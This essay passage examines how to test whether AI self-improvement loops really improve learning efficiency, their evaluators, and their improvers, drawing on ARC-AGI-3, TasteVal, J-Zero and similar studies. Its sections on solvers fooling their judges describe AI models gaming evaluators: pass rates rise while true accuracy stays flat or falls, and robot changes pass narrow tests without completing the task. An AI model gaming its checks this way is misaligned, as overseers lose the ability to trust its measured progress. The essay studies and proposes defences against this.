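To test whether a self-improvement loop makes a system learn new skills more efficiently, researchers can save the system before the first round and again after the last, then give both versions a kind of task that is new to them. They record each version's score as it gains experience, and compare how much experience each needed to reach a given score. They can measure experience in examples, actions or the cost of experiments.

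In an invented example, an earlier system begins with an error rate of 64% on the new task and halves it with every 100 examples. One possible later system halves its errors at the same rate but begins at 32%, because it happened to learn something relevant in its loop. Another begins at 64% and halves its errors every 50 examples.

| Examples needed to reach a score of | 84% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
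| Earlier system | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| Later system with a head start | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Later system that learns faster | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |

With 200 examples each, the earlier system scores 84% and the one with the head start scores 92%, though both learn at the same speed. Telling a head start from faster learning requires measuring how many examples each system needs to reach several different scores. At every score, the head start saves the same 100 examples, while the faster learner needs half as many as the earlier system. At 84% alone, the two later systems look the same because both need 100 examples.

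A comparison of scores at one fixed budget, like AIDE²'s, therefore can't tell a head start from faster learning.

### ARC-AGI, from puzzles to games

Chollet's paper introduced a benchmark now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that a shape has an inside. Every puzzle has its own rule and very few examples, which is meant to keep both P and E small. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the original.

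A learned loop can defeat this design. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a model could write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Because the private test puzzles resemble the public ones, the model would then have little left to learn during the test. The Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model's training data contained ARC material, but not that a loop had produced it.

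The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The private games differ from the public ones by design. If a fairly efficient human tester finished a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is

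(h/a)²,

with a small, capped bonus for beating the human. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. At twice the human count it keeps only 25%, so exploring is expensive, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency, but the two match only approximately. The action count includes both the moves a player makes to discover the rules and those it makes to carry out a plan, and it does not adjust for what the player already knew.

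At launch, the best models scored 0.5% or less. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
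| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have nearly the same score on the puzzles but differ by 70 points on the games. A model that scores high on the static tests therefore may not be able to learn an unfamiliar game quickly. We would expect this if some models got their puzzle scores through practice.

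Some of that gap may come from the software around the models, which greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and its best score was 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098. The other uses OpenAI's tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With those tools, the model scored 99.9% for $18,817, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the widely quoted jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% compares different test conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also scored far higher in OpenAI's own runs once it could keep its reasoning.

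A player that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out the same things again, so preserving that reasoning helps the whole system learn more efficiently without changing the weights. A loop that edits an agent's software could find improvements like this, but OpenAI's engineers supplied this one.

With the OpenAI tools and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually uses about as few actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI systems.

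Astra needed about half as much experience as a person but cost about 27 times as much. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the test set's 55 games, while the human testers' basic pay came to $12.78 for each game they attempted. Anyone claiming that a system learns more efficiently therefore has to say which resource it saves.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures efficiency in AI research. It uses eight unpublished tasks, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results but cannot run code. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiments, so the tested model can't raise its score by programming better. Each run has 40 hours of computing on a single H100 processor. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same agent and computing budget, at least two to a task,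 and the best expert attempt at each task is the baseline.

The compute multiplier compares how long two runs took to reach the weaker run's final score. If an expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results vary greatly between the eight tasks. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

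Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so they don't show most of the change. Efficiency has improved much faster than the result after the full 40 hours, which is nearly the reverse of the invented example.

Some of the efficiency probably comes from better knowledge of the field. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. Nearly all tuned, combined or altered known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either. A researcher who remembers more published recipes can reach a good score in fewer experiments without learning any faster from each one. The models also improved only slowly at predicting how an experiment would turn out, even when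 they had the earlier results from the same run.

The multiplier also depends on having a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data for four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by half or slightly more. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

### A trend across models is not a loop

The points on the TasteVal trend are separate products from more than one company. The faster growth begins with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the highest point is Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Between models, a laboratory can change the training data, amount of computation, network design and training method, and its staff choose among the results. Any of these could make the next model a more efficient researcher, even if no model contributed to its successor.

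The same applies to the rise on ARC-AGI-3 between May and September. To credit a loop with such a gain, researchers would need to test one system before and after its rounds of self-improvement, as with the proofs of open problems. They would also need a comparison run that gives the same starting model the same amount of ordinary training. If the multiplier rose from 1 to 2 with the loop and from 1 to 1.8 without it, the loop's contribution would be small.

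### Objections to measuring efficiency

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that intelligence is only efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. A test for self-improvement loops needs only the weaker claim, because a system that has become better at learning just has to show it somewhere.

Prior knowledge is a more practical problem. Chollet wrote that nobody should use a test built on core knowledge to rate systems that start with much more, and a language model trained on a large part of the internet starts with far more. But both versions in a before-and-after test began from the same pretrained model, so researchers only have to exclude what the loop added about the test task, without measuring everything the model knows.

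Testers can ensure that a system hasn't already learned the answer by drawing the task's rules at random after the self-improvement loop has ended. Suppose a game follows one of 1,024 equally likely rules, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Identifying the rule takes 10 bits, so no player can average fewer than 10 experiments, whatever it has read. If the earlier version averages 40 experiments and the later one 15, the later version's lead can't come from having known the rule in advance.

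The system may still owe its lead to practice with games of that type. A loop that trains on thousands of grid games will pick up useful habits, such as pressing each key once to see what moves, and will then need fewer actions in the next grid game. It does learn faster, but only in grid games. An experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* shows how narrow such a gain can be. Researchers built game-playing software using three public games. With one version, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game but stayed at 0.0% on a fifth.

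The best protection is to choose the test tasks after the loop has finished and to vary their format as well as their content. Developers had known the format of ARC-AGI-3 for more than five months when GPT-6 came close to a perfect score. ARC Prize considers the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. TasteVal's tasks are secret and unlike grid games, so practice for one test is less likely to explain large gains on both TasteVal and ARC-AGI-3. These gains suggest that the newest models have improved broadly, but do not show what caused the improvement.

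A third objection is that a system can learn slowly and still never stop improving. AlphaZero needed far more games of chess than any person could play, and it still surpassed every human. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives an example of progress with no gain in efficiency. A program reads an ever longer string of ones and zeros and reports after each new digit whether the number of ones is odd or even. If it starts from scratch each time, it needs n + 1 steps for a string of n digits. If it keeps the previous answer and its place in the string, it needs only two steps for each new digit. After 100 digits it has used 200 steps, compared with 5,150 if it had started over each time. Each answer would take longer than the last to produce from scratch, so the achievements keep getting deeper, but the work per digit stays at two steps and the program never changes.

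A loop could therefore escape the plateau and still fail an efficiency test. How long such a loop can keep improving depends on how the work per round grows. If the work stays constant, progress can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing. If each round takes 10% more work than the one before, round 51 takes 117 times as much as round one. If the work doubles every round, a thousandfold increase in total computing allows only about ten more rounds.

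### Less work for the next improvement

Sunehag turns this into a definition of recursive gain, in which the task to be done efficiently is improvement itself. Let w_t(q) be the least work that version t needs to produce an improvement of size q, with a fixed limit on outside information. There is a positive recursive gain if version t helped to make version t + 1 and

w_{t+1}(q) < w_t(q).

A successor also qualifies if it can make a larger improvement than its producer could with the same work and information. On this definition, recursive self-improvement is a chain of versions in which every step brings such a gain. Sunehag relates Chollet's measure to the resources needed to acquire a capability, and here the capability is a better successor.

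Sunehag measures each improvement relative to the version that makes it, because a later version may need less work to reach a fixed target simply because it starts closer. For example, if the target is 80%, a first version that scores 50% has 30 points to gain, while a second that scores 70% has only 10.

It is still difficult to decide which improvements are comparable. Going from 50% to 55% and going from 90% to 95% are both gains of five points, but the second is almost four times as large in log-odds. If the second takes twice as much work, the system has become less efficient measured in points but more efficient measured in log-odds. A swap test avoids this problem by starting both versions from the same system.

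The definition also limits how many times in a row a system can become more efficient just by doing less work. If work is counted in whole steps and the first improvement takes 1,000, the number of steps needed for an improvement of the same size can fall at most 999 times. With the outside information held fixed, a longer chain of gains must eventually include larger improvements, not just ones that take fewer steps.

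Sunehag counts human and machine work separately because one can fall while the other rises. Suppose one version needs 100 hours of researchers' time and 1,000 processor-hours to produce its successor, while the next needs 20 hours and 5,000 processor-hours for a comparable step. The next improvement may arrive sooner if researchers' time limits progress, but it will take five times as long if processor time is the limit.

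## Whether the loop's evaluator improves

A loop can make improvements more efficiently only while its evaluator can still distinguish a better version from a worse one. In many loops the evaluator is a judge, a model that scores answers. The solver, the model that produces those answers, may eventually meet every criterion the judge can apply.

Suppose a judge scores essays on structure, spelling and relevance but can't check facts. Early essays differ in all three, so training on their scores helps. Once nearly every essay does well on all three, the remaining differences in score come mostly from the judge's errors, such as slightly higher scores for a confident tone. Because GRPO scales each score by the spread within its group, it magnifies these small differences until they count as much as the large ones did before. Training against a fixed judge can therefore make the solver worse,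 rather than just fail to improve it.

A fixed evaluator that only approximates what people want to measure limits how far a system can improve. The rules of chess stayed the same throughout AlphaZero's training, but they didn't impose this limit because they determine the winner correctly at any level of play.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Sharpening works because models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, a difference called the generation-verification gap. One way to measure it is to compare the answers a judge accepts with all the answers the solver wrote. If a share p of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts a share t of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones, then

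gap = pt/(pt + (1 − p)f) − p.

With p = 0.4, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, two thirds of the accepted answers are correct. That is 27 points above the solver's average, so the solver has something to learn from. If f were also 0.9, the accepted answers would be no better than the rest. The gap also narrows as the solver improves. At p = 0.9, the answers accepted by the judge with f = 0.3 are only 6 points better than the solver's average, so the loop needs harder tasks or a better judge to keep going.

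The loop's evaluator can improve, drift, or have its errors exploited by the solver. Telling these outcomes apart requires answers from both the early rounds and the latest round whose correctness is known from a source other than the evaluator.

| Outcome | Later judge on early answers | Later judge on the newest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Better judge | More accurate than the first judge | More accurate than the first judge |
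| Drifting judge | Different verdicts, no more accurate | Different verdicts, no more accurate |
| Fooled judge | Same verdicts as before | Less accurate than on early answers |

Li and colleagues trained a judge on its own verdicts, and it drifted until it rejected nearly everything. A judge can also be fooled without changing, if the solver moves to answers on which the judge was always unreliable.

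### A solver that fools its judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far this can go. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then made the accepted answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Zhou switched off extended reasoning, which kept the model's accuracy low and left many errors for training to exploit. Zhou audited the result on 1,319 test problems with a hidden anchor, a check against known answers that neither the judge nor the training used.

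After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. The wrong answers had become shorter and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was still wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's pass rate stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about three points. Rewarding the judge's approval had therefore inflated the pass rate.

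How far the pass rate can exceed the accuracy depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept. If a is the solver's accuracy,

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − a(1 − t) ≤ 1 − a.

When the solver started at 20.9% accuracy, the difference could be at most 79 points, and it reached 73.5. With reasoning switched on, the solver's accuracy was 83.6%, so the difference could be at most 16.4 points, and it reached 8.6. A solver is therefore most able to fool its judge on tasks it usually fails. This is a problem for loops that keep making their tasks harder, because they keep giving the solver tasks of that kind.

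Judges from other model families did not solve the problem. In one run, Google's Gemma-3-12B, which had played no part in training, went from accepting 76% of wrong answers to accepting 92%. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B went from 48% to 57%. A panel that passed an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong ones. When Zhou trained a solver directly against this panel, the share of wrong answers the panel passed rose from 41% to 73%.

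Asking one judge many times doesn't help either, unless the judge is usually right about the answer in question. Lu proves that a majority of N independent checks, each right with probability at least 2/3, is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). But if a judge accepts a particular wrong answer nine times out of ten, a majority vote over many checks makes the verdict more consistent and less accurate, because the wrong answer is almost certain to be accepted.

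A more accurate judge is harder to fool, though. Haosen Wang trained small solvers against frozen judges of several sizes. At the start of the smaller solver's training, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters had a 74% chance of scoring a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and a judge with 7 billion had an 89% chance. Late in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 99% of wrong answers, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 47%. With the weakest judges, the solver became less accurate than it had been before training. Over 150 steps with one 1-billion-parameter judge, the share of the solver's answers that the judge approved rose from 62% to 100%, while the solver's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

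### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also found a remedy that used the same model as judge. Telling the model to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful had little effect, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in a test on 128 problems. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the solver's. It could see the solver's answer both times. The model could solve 93% of these problems by itself, but seeing the solver's answer apparently biased its calculation towards the same result.

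A judge that works out its own answer independently, and accepts only answers that match it, can accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate can therefore be no higher than its own error rate, here 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, so the judge that reported recomputing the answer wasn't really doing so independently.

When the training reward came from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the solver's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The solver's accuracy barely changed. Hiding the answer from the judge stops the solver from fooling it but doesn't by itself make the solver better.

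Having the judge answer the problem first also gives up the advantage that makes verification useful, because a judge that has to solve the problem can't recognise a correct answer it couldn't have found. Zhou had each judge choose the best of 16 programs for programming problems, then compared how often the judge accepted the chosen programs with how often they passed hidden tests. Answering first reduced the difference from 38 percentage points to 23 for a judge with eight billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, which usually got the problems wrong. The remedy works best when the judge is already much stronger than the solver, which may no longer be true after many rounds of improvement.

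### When the auditor shares the judge's bias

An auditor that shares the judge's weaknesses will confirm gains that aren't there. Chen and colleagues give the size of the error. Let b be the judge's bias, the amount by which it systematically overrates a system, and let λ be the fraction of that bias the auditor shares. If the auditor has no other systematic error, the expected gains satisfy

measured gain − true gain = λ × (b at the end − b at the start).

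The audit is correct on average when λ = 0 and has all of the judge's error when λ = 1. A bias that is the same for both versions, such as scoring both too high by the same amount, cancels out when they are compared.

Zhou's experiment allows an estimate of λ because the true answers are known. The table uses one of the three runs, with pass rates calculated from how often each judge accepted right and wrong answers.

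| Auditor | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 20.9% | 20.2% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 58.5% | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 92.8% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8% | 79.9% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, the loop's own judge | 71.6% | 91.8% | 1 |

Anyone who audited this loop with Gemma would have reported a 12-point gain when accuracy had fallen slightly. An auditor from another model family reduced the error but did not remove it. The estimates apply to this solver and these problems. Open-ended work has no known answers, so calculating λ this way would require an independent reference, such as a panel of experts.

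### J-Zero's changing judge

Loops that train their own judge date back to self-rewarding training in 2024, in which the model's agreement with human rankings rose slightly over the rounds. Later that year, meta-rewarding training added a step in which the model judged its own judgements, to train it in judging as well as answering. In both methods the new training signal comes from the model's existing judgements, so training can reinforce a bias as easily as correct it.

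Chu and colleagues designed J-Zero to avoid this. Each of its rounds has three stages:

1. A challenger model writes tasks and trains for five steps to write ones on which the solver scores badly.
2. The solver trains for 15 steps on the tasks where the judge's scores for its answers vary most.
3. The judge trains for eight steps on pairs of answers, learning to score one above the other.

In the third stage, the system ranks the answers in each pair by how it produced them, not by the judge's scores. In half the pairs, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's answer to the same task, since only the solver has trained to answer. For the other half, the challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer ranks above the solver's single attempt at the whole task. These pairs are meant to give the judge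 examples of answers slightly better than the solver can yet produce directly.

The assumed order is often wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. In round one it preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 88% of the time, but the combined answer to the direct one only 21% of the time. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, about 55% of the first round's labels were right by this standard, little better than chance. The combined answers first won more than half the time in round four and later won 70 to 80%, while the figure for the solver's answers fell to about 66%, so the labels improved overall as the solver did.

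The average for J-Zero's solver kept rising for all ten rounds, while R-Zero and a similar loop, G-Zero, peaked at round two. With a frozen judge, J-Zero levelled off after three rounds. The gains below are for a solver with four billion parameters.

| Benchmarks | Gain with frozen judge | Gain with changing judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable answers | 7.8 | 9.5 |
| Open-ended tasks | 6.8 | 11.2 |

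Most of the improvement would therefore have happened without changing the judge. The changing judge helped most on the open-ended tasks, which other language models grade, so the coupled-audit problem applies there. If those graders share some of the judge's biases, part of the extra 4.4 points may reflect bias. The extra 1.7 points on checkable tasks are harder to attribute to bias.

Chu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a smaller judge, of three billion parameters instead of eight billion. With the judge frozen, the solver's overall score was 35.8 with the smaller judge and 34.5 with the larger one. This fits poorly with the idea that the frozen judge's ability set the ceiling, because we would then expect the larger judge to allow more progress. They don't report how much scores vary between runs, so the difference may be chance, but so may the 1.7-point gain.

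They also tested the judge on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs with fixed labels that was not used in the loop. Its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the ten rounds. On hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, it rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, and on easy pairs it fell from 97.4% to 96.7%. Style apparently came to influence the judge's choices less, the opposite of a drift towards polished answers.

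This is fairly good evidence that the judge improved, but the improvement is small, and the judge was good to begin with: it was a reward model already trained on preferences. J-Zero may show how to keep a good judge useful as the solver improves, but it doesn't show that a loop can turn a poor judge into a good one. With a Llama model as the solver, the whole system gained only 1.1 points overall.

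### Judges tied to human grades

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious loop, which edits the code of agents and of the evaluators that grade them. The current evaluator stays fixed for a stretch of the search while challengers develop alongside it. A challenger can replace it only by scoring higher on a fixed set of labelled examples, such as proofs that people have graded. After a replacement, the loop deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so it never compares scores based on different standards.

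The labelled set gives limited protection against drift. If every estimate of an evaluator's accuracy is within η of the truth, a replacement can be worse than its predecessor by at most 2η. These losses could add up over several replacements. The bound also holds only for accuracy on examples like those in the set, and agents may produce work unlike any of them.

For mathematical proofs, the loop found a grader that agreed with the human grades more often than any alternative. The prover it guided then averaged 4.33 out of 7 from a panel of three graders, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed pipeline. But the panel included the loop's own grader. Without that grader's scores, the prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed pipeline 4.08.

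These averages imply that the loop's own grader gave the loop's prover about 4.9 and the other pipeline about 4.1, while the other two graders scored them almost equally. The loop's grader may have detected real merits that the others did not, since it was the most accurate of the three on human-graded proofs. But the prover is at least as likely to have adapted to that grader's particular errors. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because their standard errors are about 0.4, and Iacob and colleagues had no human graders assess the new proofs.

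In paper writing, the loop still outperforms one with a fixed reviewer when its own reviewer is removed from the panel. The three remaining reviewers accepted an average of 44% of its papers and 26% of the other loop's. However, all three are language models, and the share of the loop's papers that each accepted ranged from 5% to 86%, so their judgments give little idea of how good the papers are.

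The coding result has the most independent check, because hidden tests determined which programs worked. A loop that added a changing code reviewer to the usual tests produced an agent that passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a loop without the reviewer. This is useful evidence that having a reviewer helps, but testing whether the reviewer's improvement also helped would require a control with a fixed reviewer.

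DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, trains a proof verifier more directly. Human experts first graded proofs, and the verifier learned to predict their grades and list each proof's faults. A second check, called meta-verification, tested whether those faults were real, so the verifier couldn't earn its reward by inventing some. The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs.

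As the proofs improved, they became harder to grade, so DeepSeek used more computation to grade them. It checked each new proof many times and kept a reported fault only if repeated meta-verification confirmed it. It then trained the next verifier on the resulting labels, which replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds. Extra computation therefore produced better labels, much as AlphaZero's search used computation to find better moves. The method works only if the verifier can find a fault at least occasionally, because a faulty proof is labeled correct when every check misses its faults.

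### Accurate tests of the wrong thing

An evaluator can also fail because its tests don't cover the whole task, even if it scores each test correctly. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Jiaming Wang, 2026) describes a loop whose accepted changes passed their tests for 123 rounds while the robot never completed its target task, moving condiments to the top shelf of a fridge. The task took about 15 steps, but the tests mostly examined single skills.

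The chance of completing such a task is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If each of the 15 steps had an 80% chance, the robot would succeed 3.5% of the time, and raising one step to 95% would increase this only to 4.2%. If any step always fails, improving the others makes no difference. In the last twenty rounds, the robot failed to find the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes and failed to grasp the object in the fourth. The loop kept accepting new skills and installing new vision models throughout.

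Only people could change the evaluator in this loop, and one of their repairs let the coding agent fix a problem it had been capable of fixing all along. When the robot failed to locate a condiment that was out of view, the evaluator at first gave the wrong reason, and the agent kept adjusting how the robot ranked the objects it could see. After a person made the evaluator report that no camera could see the target, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, fixed a bug in it and wrote a search skill. By round 16, this kind of failure had disappeared.

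The robot's habit of stopping exactly on the boundary of the reaching test resembled the trick of the Eurisko rule that credited itself with others' discoveries. When the agent declined to change a skill, it often pointed to a real fault in the evaluator or the surrounding software, but it couldn't fix the fault itself.

### Judging research ideas

If AI systems are to improve AI research, an evaluator will have to decide which ideas are worth trying, often long before experiments can show which ones work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgment with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model had to identify the proposal that an experienced researcher had preferred. The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, where chance is 50%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

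With 92 pairs, a score has a standard error of about five points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. A loop whose judge is right 60% of the time would progress slowly, because it would get only a fifth of the benefit that a perfect judge would provide when choosing between two proposals. This assumes the judge's accuracy doesn't depend on how different the proposals are. At the researchers' estimated accuracy of 77%, the share would be just over half.

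Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question.

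The human judgements are not very consistent either. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% once researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the confident judgements. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score raised it further. A reader replying to the announcement of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models also had little time to think. More time might improve the judgements of both. But if experts disagree about most ordinary pairs of proposals, their preferences can't provide a fixed reference as graded proofs do.

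### What would count as an improved evaluator

When a judge changes every round, its scores from different rounds are not on the same scale, so rising scores are not evidence that the judge has improved. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of recursive self-improvement. In 14 of them, the loop changed its own evaluator, and eight of those 14 reported no fixed reference for the changes.

A proper comparison would have the first and last judges assess the same fresh answers from the latest solver, then check their verdicts against correct labels from a source that doesn't share their bias. The answers have to come from the latest solver because those are the ones a fooled judge would misjudge. RM-Bench doesn't meet this condition for J-Zero, since its answers come from elsewhere. The human-graded proofs don't meet it for the Red Queen Gödel Machine either.

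The later judge should also be better to train against. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one solver for the same amount, one against the first judge and one against the last, with both judges frozen, and then auditing both solvers. J-Zero's comparison with a frozen judge doesn't answer this question, because its judge kept changing as the solver trained. A judge that changes every round may be harder to exploit because its errors keep changing, even if it never becomes more accurate. A control run could test for this by switching each round between equally accurate judges that make different errors. If the solver improved as much in that run, better judging wouldn't explain the improvement.

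For research ideas, the first obstacle is that the test is too small. With two independent tests of 92 pairs, an improvement on Fable 5's 60% would have to be about 19 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. That is more than the gap between the best model and the researchers, so a judge could reach human level without the test reliably detecting the improvement.

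## Whether the improved system is a better improver

The improver is the part of a loop that proposes changes, and the judge can only choose among those proposals. If the improver never gets better, the loop depends on its original source of ideas, which is what ran out for AM. Eurisko improved its improver a little when it wrote rules against bad edits. Many current systems can rewrite the code, instructions or model that proposes their changes, but those rewrites aren't necessarily improvements.

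### Why a rising curve is not enough

Because the system and its improver change together in such a loop, nobody sees two improvers work on the same system. Chen and colleagues call this the diagonal problem. Let g(s, I) be the expected gain, on a proper audit, when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. The later improver I₁ is better than the earlier one I₀ at improving s if

g(s, I₁) > g(s, I₀).

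An ordinary run supplies g(S₀, I₀) and g(S₁, I₁), which differ in both the system and the improver.

In one example, two systems, A and B, both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. The loop runs its earlier improver on A and its later one on B.

| | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (never observed) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (never observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

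The later improver looks 0.7 better, even though the two improvers are equally good. A and B having the same score doesn't make the comparison fair, because A might need a complete redesign while B might fail only because of a misspelt file name.

Running the loop again doesn't help either if each system always comes with the same improver, because every run fills in the same two cells. Chen and colleagues prove that in this case no number of runs can show that the improver makes a difference.

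A robotics experiment shows that the starting point can matter even when the improver stays the same. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a language model with fixed weights, prompts and tools write control programs for a simulated robot. In all eight controlled comparisons, the model produced a better program by repairing the previous version than by writing a new one from scratch. The repaired program was better in five of the eight after the researchers accounted for the benefit of picking the best of several attempts.

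### The swap test

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to fill in one of the missing cells. A swap test does this in five steps:

1. Save the earlier improver, the later improver and one starting system.
2. Give each improver its own copy of that system and the same budget of computation, attempts and test results.
3. Let each produce a successor without access to the other's work or to the audit tasks.
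4. Audit both successors on the same fresh tasks.
5. Repeat with new random seeds, and preferably with other starting systems, then compare the average gains.

If one neural network both solves the tasks and proposes the changes, the earlier and later networks can each try to improve a copy of the same third system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar design and counts the total cost separately, because a better improver may have been too expensive to make.

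The starting systems have to be identical in everything except the improver. Chen and colleagues excluded a comparison from the SwarmRSI system because the later improver also inherited pieces of earlier solutions. An improver that starts with earlier solutions can get better results without being any better at finding new ones.

The result of a swap test also applies only to the starting systems used. A late improver may have become good at making small refinements to a polished program but bad at fixing a crude one. Testing both improvers on an early and a late system would reveal this.

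Many researchers instead run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. This measures whether letting the improver change was worthwhile over the run, but the two improvers are soon working on different systems. Suppose both runs start with system A, and an early edit to the improver happens to lead the first run to system B, which is easy to improve. Every later gain in that run is then large, and it wins. The edit did help, but the final improver may be no better than the original at improving either A or B. The comparison can also miss a better improver if the first run used so much of its budget developing it that little was left for using it.

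### How often researchers run it

Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' main sample, 26 claim that the improved system is a better improver. Only four of these (15%, 95% interval 6% to 34%) ran a swap test with identical starting systems and a matched budget.

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, same start, matched budget | 4 |
| Same start, budget not stated as matched | 3 |
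| Changing improver against frozen improver over a run | 7 |
| Some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator | 9 |
| None | 3 |

These figures are more reliable than most in that survey because a human coder checked every improver comparison without knowing the earlier codes. The new method did better in 22 of the 23 studies with any comparison. Two further studies, one of them AIDE², ran the matched test without claiming a better improver.

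### STOP

The oldest of the four tests is from 2023. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an improver that is a short program. It receives another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also receive its own code. If L is the language model and û is a score for improvers, each new improver is

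I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

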